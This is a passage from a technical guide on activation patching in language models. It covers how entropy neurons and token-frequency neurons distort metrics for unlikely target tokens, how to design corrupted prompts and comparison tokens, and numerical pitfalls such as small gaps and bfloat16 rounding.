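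Entropy neurons work through the final normalisation. They write almost entirely to about a dozen directions in the 768-dimensional residual stream that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero. This output has little direct effect on the logits, but it increases the size of the residual stream. The final normalisation divides the stream by its size, so the parts that do determine the logits shrink. The logits move closer together and the probabilities become more even, which means the entropy is higher.

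To test this account, the team fixed each neuron's activation at its average value and measured how much the model's loss changed on web text. They then repeated the measurement while holding the normalisation's divisor at its original value. Holding the divisor fixed made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it made a substantial difference for six entropy neurons, some of which kept only a small fraction of their effect on the loss.

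Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in seven models from five families. Fixing the divisor removed about 80% of these neurons' effect in GPT-2 small, Phi-2 and Llama 2 7B, but only 30% to 40% in Pythia 410M, Pythia 1B and Gemma 2B. In those last three models, much of the effect therefore reaches the logits directly.

The strongest example in GPT-2 small, neuron 11.2378, seems to act as a hedge against confident mistakes. When the model read a 100-token passage twice in a row, it became far more confident the second time. Holding this neuron at its average from the first reading made the model even more confident, reducing entropy by up to 70%. In naturally occurring repetitions, the reduction was up to 20%. Two prompts that repeat different amounts of text may therefore also differ in how active their entropy neurons are, and a patch would transfer that difference from one run to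 the other.

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) provides further evidence for the mechanism. Baroni and colleagues replaced every normalisation in the GPT-2 models with a fixed linear step and briefly retrained the models. In GPT-2 medium, disabling the top three entropy neurons then had no effect on the loss. Retraining with the normalisation left in place also weakened these neurons, so removing the normalisation explains only part of the change. The model without normalisation was overconfident, with an average entropy of 2.53 instead of 2.86, though Baroni and colleagues suspect that the loss of the neurons' effect is not the only reason.

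Later work suggests that entropy neurons do more than rescale. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini et al., 2025) gave models false statements such as "Paris is the capital of Italy" and then asked them to complete the same sentence. The models had assigned very low probabilities to the false answers beforehand. Among prompts where Phi-1.5 had given neither the true answer nor the false one, disabling 12 entropy neurons made it switch to the false answer 2.5% of the time, compared with 0.3% for random sets of neurons. The effect is small, but rescaling alone would leave the logits in nearly the same order, so it would rarely change the answer.

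*The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) offers a possible explanation. In ten models, Xu altered the final residual stream along the 5% of directions that the unembedding amplifies least. Compared with random changes of the same length, these changes moved the logits less but altered the predicted probabilities several times as much. These directions account for a large share of the difference between the model's leading candidates, such as "cup" and "glass" after "She poured the milk into the". The result held whether Xu fixed the normalisation's divisor or recalculated it. Writing to these directions can therefore change which likely token ranks first, as well as how confident the model is.

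Entropy neurons are likely to appear in chat models too. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons in base models and their post-trained versions.

### Token frequency neurons

When a model's next-token prediction is uncertain, the model can fall back on how common each token is in general. In Pythia 410M, whose training text is public, Stolfo and colleagues found that higher-entropy outputs tended to be closer to the overall token frequencies.

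Token frequency neurons control this directly. If f(j) is the frequency of token j in the training text, an idealised neuron of this kind changes each logit by

change in z(j) = c × (log f(j) − average log frequency),

where c is positive if the neuron promotes common tokens and negative if it promotes rare ones. To find such neurons, the team fixed each last-layer neuron at its average activation, as before, and then restored the part of the logits that follows this frequency pattern. If restoring it removes much of the neuron's effect, the neuron works mainly through token frequency. In GPT-2 small and Pythia 1B, it removed about 60% of the effect for the clearest examples. GPT-2's training text is not public, so the team estimated its token frequencies from a similar collection of web pages.

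Neuron 23.417 in Pythia 410M lowers the logits of common tokens and raises those of rare ones. This brings the output closer to the true token frequencies, which suggests that the model otherwise predicts common tokens too often.

Models also handle frequency outside individual neurons. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) describes a single direction in the unembedding that represents token frequency, and treats frequency neurons as one way the model writes to it. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) found that a fixed bias in the last stage of GPT-2 and BERT makes frequent words more likely.

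### What this means for an unlikely target

The effects on patching an unlikely target are derived from these mechanisms, and Stolfo and colleagues did not measure them. A patch that activates entropy neurons enough to shrink every logit by a fifth acts like the scaling patch in the invented example, so if the target is 9.1 logits below the dominant token, the gap narrows by about 1.8 logits.

Suppose the dominant token is 10,000 times as common in the training text as the target. A frequency neuron that promotes rare tokens with a coefficient of 0.2 raises the target by 0.2 × log(10,000), or about 1.84, relative to the dominant token. It raises every other token of the target's frequency by the same amount.

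A common token such as "No" can still be very unlikely after a particular prompt. Because "Yes" is also common, a frequency neuron would hardly change the logit difference between the two, but an entropy neuron would.

Ordinary attention heads can cause a milder version of the same problem, because any patch that changes the size of the residual stream changes the divisor. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give a formula for this. Let S be the divisor before a head is disabled and S′ the divisor afterwards. If no later component responds,

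change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × direct change,

where the direct change is what the head's removal would do at the original scale. Subtracting this equation for one token from the same equation for another gives an identical formula for their logit difference.

Disabling a head often reduces the norm of the residual stream, so the final LayerNorm divides by a smaller number, which scales up the remaining logits. Rushing and Nanda examined one head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was highest. Replacing the head's output with its output on unrelated text lowered the LayerNorm divisor in 91% of those cases. They consider even a ratio of 1.02 between the original and new divisors (S/S′) large enough to matter.

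For an unlikely target, a ratio of 1.02 can reverse the sign of a result. Suppose a head lowers the target's logit by 0.15 relative to a dominant token that is 9.1 logits higher. Disabling the head should raise the logit difference by about 0.15. But if disabling it also stretches all the logits by 2%, the stretch lowers the difference by 0.18, so the measured change is −0.03 and the head appears to help the target slightly. If the comparison token has the same logit as the target, the first term of the formula is zero and the measured change is the correct 0.15.

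### Matching the comparison token

A comparison token with about the same probability and frequency as the target cancels most of both effects. The table, also derived, shows how much the target gains relative to four possible comparison tokens when all logits shrink by a fifth, or when a neuron promotes rare tokens with a coefficient of 0.2.

| Comparison token | Gain from shrinking | Gain from the frequency neuron |
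|---|---|---|
| 9.1 logits higher, 10,000 times as common | 1.82 | 1.84 |
| Equal logit, 10,000 times as common | 0 | 1.84 |
| 9.1 logits higher, equally common | 1.82 | 0 |
| 0.5 logits higher, twice as common | 0.10 | 0.14 |

Matching on probability alone is not enough. After "The capital of France is", the word "of" may be about as unlikely as the name of an obscure village, but it is far more common in general.

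Matching on frequency also helps with the shrinking effect, because the frequency bias in GPT-2's last stage is added after the division and does not shrink. Suppose the target and comparison tokens have equal logits, but the bias contributes 1 more to the target's. The parts that shrink must then contribute 1 less to the target's logit. Shrinking them by a fifth reduces that gap to 0.8, which raises the target by 0.2 relative to the comparison token. Tokens of similar frequency should receive a similar bias, which reduces this error.

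Another reason to match on frequency is that a model may process rare tokens less well. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), which deliberately varies token frequency when searching for circuits, cites evidence that models copy repeated text less reliably when its tokens are rare, even though the task is the same. But very rare tokens make poor comparisons even for a very rare target. *Distributed Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025), a study of how models handle rare tokens, excluded the rarest ones because their behaviour was inconsistent.

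Even a close match in frequency is imperfect. About 40% of the effect of the clearest frequency neurons in GPT-2 small and Pythia 1B remained after the team restored the frequency pattern, and this remainder may differ between two tokens of equal frequency.

### When the general shift is the answer

Cancelling these effects would be a mistake if the question is why the model gives rare words substantial probability. Suppose hundreds of rare words are more likely under a prompt for unusual vocabulary than under one for plain English. A neuron like 23.417 could explain much of this difference, but the logit difference between two equally rare words would give it a score near zero.

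Liu and colleagues found evidence that some neurons matter especially for rare tokens. They disabled last-layer neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia models one at a time and measured the change in loss on rare and common tokens separately. For rare tokens, about 1% of the neurons had a much larger influence than the rest, but they found no such group for common tokens. They measured the size of each change but not its direction, so the study does not show whether these neurons promote rare tokens in general or only particular ones.

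*Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* reports that weakening GPT-2's frequency bias by a suitable amount made its generated text more diverse while keeping it fluent. A researcher could study a shift like this by measuring the log-odds of a whole set of rare words, because that metric includes a general rise that a matched comparison would remove.

### Repeating the patch with the normalisation fixed

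A direct way to detect the rescaling effect is to adapt the test that revealed the entropy neurons:

1. Run the prompt that will receive the patch, and record the divisor in the final normalisation at the position of the prediction.
2. Apply the patch as usual and calculate the metric.
3. Apply the same patch again, but divide by the recorded value instead of the new one.

If the score is 1.8 in the ordinary run and close to zero with the divisor fixed, the patch worked mainly by rescaling the logits. If the score hardly changes, the final rescaling contributed little to the effect. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, a study of the backup heads in the indirect object task, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that freezing the normalisation made these heads easier to identify. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) applies the same idea to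 gradient estimates, treating the divisor as a constant so that rescaling does not hide a component's direct contribution.

The fixed run is a diagnostic and should not replace the ordinary one, because the real model does rescale. Baroni and colleagues estimated the direct effect of each attention head in GPT-2 small on the correct token's logit with the divisor fixed, and their estimates were off by an average of 49% of the true effect. That figure is probably high for patching, because they removed each head's output completely. Rushing and Nanda found that this changes the size of the residual stream more than substituting the head's output from another text.

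Fixing the divisor can also move results in either direction. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) describes setting a few exceptionally large activations to zero in two models. With those activations zeroed, fixing the divisor at the places where they occurred raised the smaller model's average benchmark score from 4.5% to 15.2% but lowered the larger model's from 28.9% to 22.3%.

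The test does not account for rescaling before the final normalisation. Every layer normalises its input, so a patch in an early layer can change the divisors in all later layers, and so what those layers compute. Fixing those divisors as well would isolate more of the effect, but would take the model further from its normal operation. The test also does not prevent later heads and neurons from compensating for the patch, which is known as self-repair. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation accounts for at most about 30% of self-repair on average, and they treat that figure as a rough guide.

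Token frequency neurons also pass the test unchanged, because they act on the logits directly. A researcher can detect them by restoring the frequency pattern in the patched run's logits to its level before the patch, as Stolfo and colleagues did, and checking how much of the score remains. This requires an estimate of token frequencies, and it also removes any genuine effect on the target that follows the same pattern.

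## Designing the corrupted prompt and the gap to be recovered

The choice of corrupted prompt determines which components can show an effect, because patching traces only what differs between the two runs. It also sets the target's probability before patching. In the indirect object task, "Mary" started at 0.03, 0.0005 or 0.13 depending on the corruption, and the probability metric detected one, none or both of the negative name movers, respectively.

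### Token replacement and Gaussian noising

Token replacement swaps the key words for similar ones with the same number of tokens, so the corrupted prompt is an ordinary sentence with its own answer. Gaussian noising keeps the words and adds random values to their embeddings. Zhang and Nanda set the noise at three times the standard deviation of the embeddings, the same level Meng and colleagues used. Despite the name, experiments with Gaussian noising usually patch in the denoising direction, from the clean run into the noisy one.

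Noisy embeddings are unlike anything the model was trained on, so Zhang and Nanda looked for signs that they disrupt the indirect object circuit. In clean runs, the name movers gave the right name an average of 0.58 of their attention. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" preserved this pattern but exchanged the two names' roles. Adding noise to the second "John" instead split the attention almost evenly, with 0.26 on the right name and 0.21 on the other.

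Zhang and Nanda then restored the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers. Under token replacement, this recovered 1.04 of the gap in logit difference, which amounts to full restoration. Under noise, it recovered only 0.49, and the name movers' attention did not return to normal. They suspect that the noise also reaches the name movers by other routes. Someone using only noise could easily have concluded that the S-inhibition heads account for about half of the gap. They acknowledge that the evidence is tentative, and it comes from one circuit in one small model.

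The two corruptions also give different results for factual recall. When Zhang and Nanda restored MLP layers in GPT-2 XL at the last token of the subject, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, while token replacement produced hardly any. The peak was two to five times as high under noise, and the difference remained when they changed the metric. For addition and subtraction in GPT-J, however, token replacement gave the sharper peak, by up to a factor of four, and for multiplication the two nearly matched.

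We can't tell from the height of a peak which corruption is right. The task about years is more informative because earlier researchers had already mapped its circuit. Patching with token replacement mostly identified heads in that circuit, while patching with noise identified a scattered set. Only heads 7.10 and 9.1 appeared under both corruptions on all three metrics.

Noise seems to affect logit difference less than the other metrics. When Zhang and Nanda added noise to the second "John", logit difference still revealed three of the four S-inhibition heads, the same number as with token replacement, but probability and KL divergence revealed only two.

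A more basic drawback of noise for an unlikely target is that it supplies no natural comparison token. "The Colosseum is in" has the answer "Rome", which can serve as the comparison token, but a noisy version of the Eiffel Tower prompt has no answer of its own. Zhang and Nanda took the comparison token from the matching token replacement, which is possible only if such a replacement exists.

Noise can even make a rare target more likely. In the example where "No" has a probability of 0.008 and "Yes" 0.98, suppose noise makes the model less certain and cuts "Yes" to 0.60. If the other tokens share the freed probability in proportion to their original probabilities, each becomes 20 times as likely, and "No" rises to 0.16. The target is then more likely in the corrupted run than in the clean one, so a further rise would appear as damage in a recovery score based on its probability.

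Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can still complete the prompt correctly. Zhang and Nanda recommend token replacement wherever possible, and noise only where no similar word exists or the tokens do not line up.

### Which words to change

Even with token replacement, the result depends on which words the researcher replaces. Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to corrupt an indirect object sentence. The table gives the three names in order of appearance and the right answer after each change.

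| Change | Names in order | Right answer | What patching traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean prompt) | John, Mary, John | Mary | |
| New names in the same pattern | Alice, Bob, Alice | Bob | Where the model represents the names |
| Last name changed to the other one | John, Mary, Mary | John | The identity and position of the right answer |
| Both names exchanged throughout | Mary, John, Mary | John | The identity of the right answer, but not its position |
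| No name repeated | John, Mary, Alice | None | Whether any name is repeated |
| Three unrelated names | Alice, Bob, Charlie | None | All the components involved |

When Zhang and Nanda changed only the second "John", every combination of corruption method and metric missed name movers 9.6 and 10.0. When they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead, they found the name movers, but no combination found any S-inhibition heads.

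The S-inhibition heads may be missing because the corrupted prompt no longer contains "Mary". With the first two names replaced, it reads "Alice and Bob … John". Restoring an S-inhibition head mainly affects which position the name movers avoid, so their attention should move to the second name. That name is now "Bob", so the shift does not help recover "Mary". Only heads that carry the name "Mary" itself can restore it. The same pattern should appear for a rare target whenever the corrupted prompt removes its only mention, because components that direct attention to that mention will then score close to zero.

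In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) corrupted multiple-choice questions by moving either the letter of the correct option or its text. They then copied the whole residual stream at the line break after an option into the option with the same letter in the corrupted prompt. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, this patch recovered 0.94 of the gap when the letter had moved, but only 0.18 when the text had moved. In Qwen3-8B, it recovered 0.72 when the letter had moved and 0.91 when the text had moved. Because the patch was the same in each case, a claim that a position "carries the answer" means little unless it specifies how the prompt was corrupted.

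Heimersheim and Nanda advise making small changes to the prompt for exploration, because they narrow down what each component responds to. To confirm a proposed circuit, they advise varying everything the circuit is supposed to handle. Separate small changes also help when the completion depends on two words together. In their invented example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", and replacing "Nobel" in one set of prompts and "Peace" in another shows which component depends on which word.

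### The direction of the patch

When the target is likely in the clean run, noising leaves it room to fall. This matters mainly when the metric is probability. On a logarithmic scale, a target can fall from any starting point, so researchers can choose between denoising and noising based on whether they want to know what is sufficient for the effect or what is necessary.

*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures a model's preference for "safer" over "riskier" after the words "I became slightly". It patches between two runs in both directions and averages the recovery scores. The two scores are on the same scale because exchanging the runs changes only the sign of the gap. However, the average hides whether a component is necessary or sufficient for the effect. Suppose two heads raise a rare word's logit only when both are intact. Each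 scores 0 under denoising and 1 under noising, for an average of 0.5. A head that independently supplies half of an effect scores 0.5 in both directions, so its average is the same. Reporting the two scores separately distinguishes these cases and requires no extra computation.

Zhang and Nanda tested only denoising and left the comparison with noising to later work. Their results on metrics and corruptions may not carry over to noising.

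### A target that is unlikely in both runs

When the target is unlikely in both runs, the corrupted prompt should change the target's probability and as little else as possible. It should differ from the clean prompt only in the feature that the researcher thinks favours the target, and the dominant token and the form of the sentence should stay the same. The standard advice to flip the model's answer does not apply in this case.

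For example, suppose the clean prompt is "Her coat is green. On a clear day the sky is" and the corrupted prompt is "Her coat is brown. On a clear day the sky is". The dominant token is "blue" in both. The target is "green", and the hypothesis is that mentioning a colour makes the model slightly more likely to repeat it. In an invented set of results, "blue" has a probability of 0.9 in both runs, and "red", which neither prompt mentions, has 0.001 in both. "Green" has 0.004 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run, while "brown" has 0.001 in the clean run and 0.004 in the corrupted run.

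The last column of the table shows the recovery score of a patch that restores nothing and shrinks every logit in the corrupted run by 10%.

| Comparison token | Logit difference, clean | Logit difference, corrupted | Gap | Score for shrinking the logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| brown | 1.39 | −1.39 | 2.77 | 0.05 |
| red | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 | 0 |
| blue | −5.42 | −6.80 | 1.39 | 0.49 |

Comparing "green" with "brown" recreates the standard design on a small scale, since each prompt favours its own token, and it gives the largest gap. But a patch that only removes the boost to "brown" scores 0.5 without making "green" any more likely relative to other colours. The same patch scores zero when "red" is the comparison token, so using both comparisons shows whether a component supports the new colour or only erases the old one. "Blue" is the least useful comparison token, because a general loss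 of confidence looks like half of the effect.

In the unpatched runs, "green" should rise relative to both "brown" and "red" when the coat is green. If it doesn't, the mention of the coat is not what favours the target, and patching will trace a difference that has little to do with the coat.

The dominant token also needs checking. If "blue" fell from 0.98 to 0.90 between the runs because only its own logit changed, every other token would become five times as likely. This alone would raise the log-probability of "green" by 1.61, which is more than the whole effect in the example.

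Token positions should line up in the two prompts, so that each activation from one run has a clear counterpart in the other. A language model processes text from left to right, so the activations before the coat's colour are identical in both runs. Patching any of them must leave the output unchanged, apart from rounding, so this is a quick way to check the code for mistakes.

Positions after the changed word offer no such guarantee, because attention can bring information about the colour to any of them. Niu, Zhu and Che (2026), in *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, found a similar spread in two models that read bar charts. They changed the height of one bar by one axis tick, then restored image tokens from the original chart. Tokens covering the part of the bar that had changed recovered between 0.78 and 0.94 of the gap, depending on the model and on how they matched tokens to the image. Tokens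 covering the unchanged part of the same bar recovered between 0.33 and 0.49. A recovery score of 0.4 can therefore come from a position where the input has not changed, so judging such a score requires a control position of this kind.

### Which prompts researchers leave out

Experiments on rare targets are scarce partly because researchers tend to keep only prompts that the model answers well. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small model with only eight neurons active per layer at a time, then searched for the fewest neurons that reproduce a prediction. They began with one prompt and added 15 more to see whether the result was typical. In all 15, the target had a probability of at least 0.80. A median of 12 neurons was enough to keep 95% of the target's probability.

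This experiment set the other neurons to zero instead of patching between prompts, but it shows why results for likely targets may not extend to rare ones. The score is the target's probability with only the circuit active, divided by its probability in the full model. If the target starts at 0.80, the score cannot exceed 1.25. If it starts at 0.001, removing the neurons that suppress it could in principle raise the score to 1,000. A score near 1 would then be much weaker evidence that the circuit is complete, because large contributions in opposite directions could cancel.

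Selecting prompts can also exclude the behaviour under study. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked why models miscount letters in words such as "apple". The models' accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing among three counts, and the paper argues that late layers suppress right answers that earlier layers have encoded. For patching, Datta and colleagues kept a pair of prompts only if the right count's logit in the clean run exceeded the average logit of its two main rivals, and if corruption reduced this margin by more than 0.5. This removes the cases where suppression is strongest, but some failures remain. For example, a right answer with a logit of 5 meets the first condition against rivals at 6 and 2, whose average is 4, even though the model gives the wrong answer.

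Niu and colleagues kept only chart pairs on which both of their models read both charts correctly, and they state that failures are outside the study's scope. When the axis scale was changed, one of the models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, read both charts correctly in 72% of pairs, so the filter removed more than a quarter of those pairs.

In *Failure by Interference*, all of the GPT-2 models had 0% accuracy on code that needed four closing brackets, so a filter on correct answers would have removed every one of those examples. The paper instead measured how much each component directly contributes to the logits. It found that some components reliably favour the right token, but less reliable ones outweigh them. In CodeLlama-7b, one attention head taken alone picked the right number of brackets almost every time, while the full model averaged 96%. Amplifying the reliable components raised the accuracy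 of some models from 0% to about 100%. This is good evidence that a model can have a mechanism for producing a token it almost never outputs, and a filter on correct answers can miss that mechanism.

Filtering is justified because a score of 1 means little if the clean run does not show the behaviour. For a rare target, the equivalent condition is that the clean run favours the target over its comparison token more than the corrupted run does. This condition sets no minimum probability for the target, but filtering on it still changes what the result describes. If mentioning a green coat raises "green" relative to its comparison token on only 60 of 100 prompts, patching those 60 explains how the effect works there, but not why it is absent from the other 40.

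### When the gap is close to zero

A recovery score divides by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, so one prompt with a tiny gap can dominate the average. The relative measure from the arithmetic studies has the same problem with small divisors. The gap can also be negative, which reverses the order of the components on that prompt.

Gaps close to zero are likely with rare targets, because the feature under study may have little effect on some prompts. Suppose a patch raises the logit difference by 0.14 on each of 20 prompts. On 19 of them the gap is 1.39, so the score is 0.10. On the last prompt the corrupted run favours the target slightly more than the clean run, so the gap is −0.02 and the score is −7. The average over all 20 is −0.26, which makes the component appear to hurt the target even though it helped by the same amount on every prompt.

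Rounding makes small gaps even less reliable. The 16-bit format bfloat16 stores numbers between 16 and 32 in steps of 0.125. If a model's logits lie in that range and the code keeps them in this format, a gap of 0.02 is too small to measure.

Niu and colleagues report that no gap in their chart data was smaller than 0.000001. This check rules out division by zero, but a gap of 0.01 would pass it and still multiply every effect by 100. Requiring the models to answer both charts correctly probably gives more protection, because the preference then has to switch from one answer to the other. With a rare target there is no such switch, so the minimum gap has to be large enough to give that protection by itself. Datta and colleagues' threshold of 0.5 logits is more useful for this.

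However, Datta and colleagues' averaging method brings back some of the risk. They weight each score by its absolute size so that many scores near zero do not dilute a strong effect. If nine scores are 0.1 and one is 5, the ordinary average is 0.59 and the weighted average is 4.25. When an extreme score comes from a small gap, this weighting magnifies the error.

A simple remedy is to average before dividing. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) divides the average effect of an intervention by the average effect of a much larger reference patch. In the example with 20 prompts, dividing the average effect of 0.14 by the average gap of 1.32 gives 0.11, close to the score on the 19 ordinary prompts. This weights each prompt in proportion to its gap, so prompts where the feature has little influence have little effect on the score. The method can still fail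 if positive and negative gaps cancel out. The paper guards against this by resampling its prompts many times and confirming that the average in the denominator is positive in every resample.

Another option is to drop the ratio. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues, 2026) studies models that score how likely two passages are to share an author. Some of these models give such similar scores to right and wrong matches that tiny changes produce very large recovery percentages. The paper's main results therefore use rank recovery, which no single case can dominate. It is the share of cases in which the patched model still scores the same-author passage above the other one.

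Rank recovery misses any change too small to alter the order. When Kulumba and colleagues tracked models through training, they found it too coarse for the early stages and went back to percentages, keeping the extreme values. For rare targets, the usefulness of rank recovery depends on the comparison token. In the coat example, fully restoring the clean run would move "green" from below "brown" to above it, so rank recovery would detect the change. In the "No" and "Yes" example, "No" remains far below "Yes" even after full restoration, so rank recovery would stay at zero.

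### Scores that do not measure success

Even with a large gap, a score of 1 does not always mean that a patch has restored the behaviour. Wong and colleagues found scores above 1 when they patched just before the model gives its answer. They describe these scores as overshoot, because the right answer's logit was higher than in the clean run. Their metric is the raw logit of a single token, so a shift shared by all the logits could push the score above 1 without making the answer more probable.

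In some experiments, the clean run isn't the right end point. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two numbers. In one case, the clean prompt contained 99 and 61, and the corrupted prompt contained 12 and 61. When the researchers copied part of the clean activation at the first number into the corrupted run, the model answered 12. The patch made the model treat the first number as the larger one but didn't carry over the number 99.

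The answer 12 is therefore unlikely in both original runs and likely only in the patched one. A metric that tracked the clean answer, 99, would have missed the effect. Hindupur and colleagues instead measured the logit difference between 12 and 61, using the first digit of each number, and divided its change by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. That gap averaged 10 to 13 logits, large enough to give stable scores. But 12 is not one of the two numbers compared in the clean prompt, so it is the wrong answer in both the clean and corrupted runs. Most of the gap probably comes from 61, which is the right answer in the corrupted run but not in the clean one.

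Hindupur and colleagues therefore use the gap only as a rough scale and do not treat a score of 1 as full success. For three numbers, where some patches almost never changed the model's answer, they take the score to measure how far the logits moved. They separately report how often the patched run gives the predicted answer. In many experiments on rare targets, patches will likewise shift the logits measurably without changing the model's top choice.

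## A procedure for patching with an unlikely target

Most of the practical advice on patching metrics comes from two papers. Zhang and Nanda base theirs mainly on experiments. They advise against probability, prefer token replacement to noise, and suggest corrupting different words in turn. Heimersheim and Nanda write from practice, and present the blog version of their guide as "experience and opinions". They advise researchers to compute several metrics, check each answer's logit separately, and treat exploration and confirmation as different tasks. Both papers favour logit difference. Neither was designed to test targets that are unlikely in both runs, so a procedure for such targets also has to rely on the mathematics of the metrics.

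Suppose the prompt is "The mechanic had not spoken for years, and his voice had begun to". The most likely next word is "fade", but the model gives "rust", an unusual but apt choice, a probability of 0.002. In the corrupted prompt, "teacher" replaces "mechanic", and the probability of "rust" is 0.0001.

### 1. State the question and choose the prompts

"Why might the model write 'rust'?" could mean "What makes 'rust' more likely than similar verbs when the sentence is about a mechanic?" or "What keeps 'fade' so far ahead?" A component that lowers "fade" helps answer only the second question, so the researcher should write down which one they are asking before seeing any results. This example assumes the first question.

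The two prompts differ in one word and should have the same number of tokens. The researcher also needs pairs with other occupations, such as "welder" and "lawyer", and with other sentence forms.

It also helps to check whether the target token could be the start of a longer word. A tokeniser may split "rustle" into "rust" and "le", and the probability of the token "rust" would then cover both words. Scoring "rust" together with the full stop after it would exclude "rustle". Niu and colleagues avoid a similar problem with long numbers by adding up the log-probabilities of every token in the answer.

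### 2. Choose two comparison tokens

The comparison tokens should be about as rare as the target, both after this prompt and in general, and fit the sentence equally well. "Rot" and "sour" would work, since neither is closely related to metal. Using two comparison tokens makes it possible to distinguish a patch that raises "rust" from one that lowers only one of them.

| Token | Probability after "mechanic" | Probability after "teacher" |
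|---|---|---|
| rust | 0.002 | 0.0001 |
| rot | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| sour | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| fade | 0.6 | 0.6 |

"Rust" becomes 20 times as likely while the other three stay the same, so its logit difference from each rises by 3.00. If "rot" had also become 20 times as likely, the word "mechanic" would be making verbs of decay in general more likely, and the researcher would have to change the question.

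### 3. Record raw values for every patch

For each patch and each prompt, the researcher should save the logits of the target, both comparison tokens and the dominant token, along with the log normaliser (log Z) and the mean logit over the vocabulary. These six numbers are enough to calculate the target's probability, log-probability, log-odds and centred logit, and the logit differences between these tokens, without running the model again. KL divergence and rank need the whole distribution, so the code must compute them during the run or store all the logits.

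The table shows three invented patches into the "teacher" run. The first five rows are changes in the recorded values, and the last four follow from them by subtraction.

| Change in | Patch A | Patch B | Patch C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of "rust" | 1.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Logit of "rot" | 0 | 0 | −1.50 |
| Logit of "sour" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Logit of "fade" | 0 | −1.50 | 0 |
| Log normaliser | 0.00 | −0.63 | 0.00 |
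| Log-probability of "rust" | 1.50 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| "Rust" minus "rot" | 1.50 | 0 | 1.50 |
| "Rust" minus "sour" | 1.50 | 0 | 0 |
| "Rust" minus "fade" | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0 |

Only patch A restores "rust" specifically. Measured by log-probability, patch B appears to restore a fifth of the effect, although it does nothing for "rust" in particular. If "rot" were the only comparison token, patch C would look as good as patch A.

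Heimersheim and Nanda suggest keeping results in one large table, with a row for each patch and a column for each metric. They regard agreement between several metrics as stronger evidence than any single metric. Agreement between log-probability and two matched logit differences is more informative than agreement between probability, log-probability and log-odds, because those three all depend only on the target's probability.

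### 4. Check the arithmetic and the baselines

Two tests catch mistakes in the code. The first is to check that a run with no patch reproduces the original probability exactly, as Rana did. The second is to copy the residual stream at every position of one layer, which must restore the whole gap. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves this for prompts of equal length with aligned positions. In the invented case, that patch must raise the difference between "rust" and "rot" by 3.00.

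A computer can easily represent a probability of 0.0001, but much smaller probabilities can round to exactly zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, this happens to tokens roughly 100 logits below the top one. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, got infinite KL divergences from Pythia-160M for this reason. Blanchard, Higham and Higham (2019), in *Accurately Computing the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions*, warn that the exponentials in softmax can easily overflow or underflow, especially at low precision. The usual remedy is to subtract the largest logit before taking exponentials and add it back after taking the log of the sum. According to *What Is the Log-Sum-Exp Function?* (2021), error analysis shows that this method is reliable. The researcher should then work with log-probabilities throughout and never compute a probability first and then take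 its log.

That does not help if rounding has already damaged the logits. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) notes that even a careful softmax cannot recover differences lost when the model computed its logits. *Transformers as Generic Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports an extreme case in Pythia-70M, where some logits are near 1,000 and neighbouring bfloat16 values can be 8 apart. Running the model in bfloat16 raised its loss from 4.55 to 6.68, but storing only the weights in bfloat16 and calculating in 32 bits gave 4.56. 32-bit arithmetic is therefore worth the extra compute when measuring small effects on a rare token.

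If the arithmetic has to stay in bfloat16, the clean, corrupted and patched runs should use the same batch size and attention implementation. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) found that changing the batch size moved a Gemma model's activations slightly more than switching from 32-bit to bfloat16 did. In *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026), two standard implementations of attention agreed to within 0.0001 on every logit in 32-bit arithmetic, but not in bfloat16.

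Before dividing by the gap between the clean and corrupted logit differences, the researcher should plot both values for every prompt, because small gaps produce extreme scores. Wu and colleagues measured how far a circuit's behaviour differs from the full model's, as a fraction of this gap. On one prompt, the error was 0.267 for a circuit with 31 connections and rose to about 80 when they added more. Across prompts, the largest relative errors came from gaps near zero, while the undivided errors tended to grow with the gap. The extreme scores therefore came from the division and did not mean that those circuits had failed. Plotting the effects in logits beside the recovery scores can show when division has inflated a score.

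### 5. Explore one component at a time

Exploratory patching is a search for components that might be involved. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest starting with large pieces, such as the residual stream at each layer and position, then moving to individual heads and MLP layers. The last stage is path patching, in which the new activation reaches only one chosen later component. This shows whether one component affects another directly or through a third.

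When single layers have small effects, one option is to patch several at once. Zhang and Nanda found that, for factual recall in GPT-2 XL, patching windows of 3, 5 and 10 MLP layers gave peaks 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects. They recommend trying single layers first and interpreting a window's score as a joint effect of all its layers.

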